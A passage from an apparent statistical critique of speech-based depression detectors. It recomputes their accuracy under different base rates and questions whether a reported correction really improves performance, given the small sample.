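accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate).

The next table applies this to the counts reconstructed from Hu and colleagues' scores. The outer columns use the training set's 63 women and 79 men, first with their own base rates and then with the rates swapped.

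| Detector | Training base rates | Actual test group | Swapped base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA, uncorrected | 70.6% | 68.1% | 65.6% |
| STA, subtraction | 69.2% | 70.2% | 70.3% |
| NetVLAD, uncorrected | 82.7% | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| NetVLAD, subtraction | 82.1% | 83.0% | 83.5% |

With the training base rates, both uncorrected detectors are slightly more accurate than the corrected ones. The published gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend on the test group's nearly equal base rates. However, all these figures come from 47 people, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

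This calculation assumes that depression sounds the same in every population. Different microphones, accents or interview questions would change the error rates, so the comparison also needs recordings from at least one other clinic.
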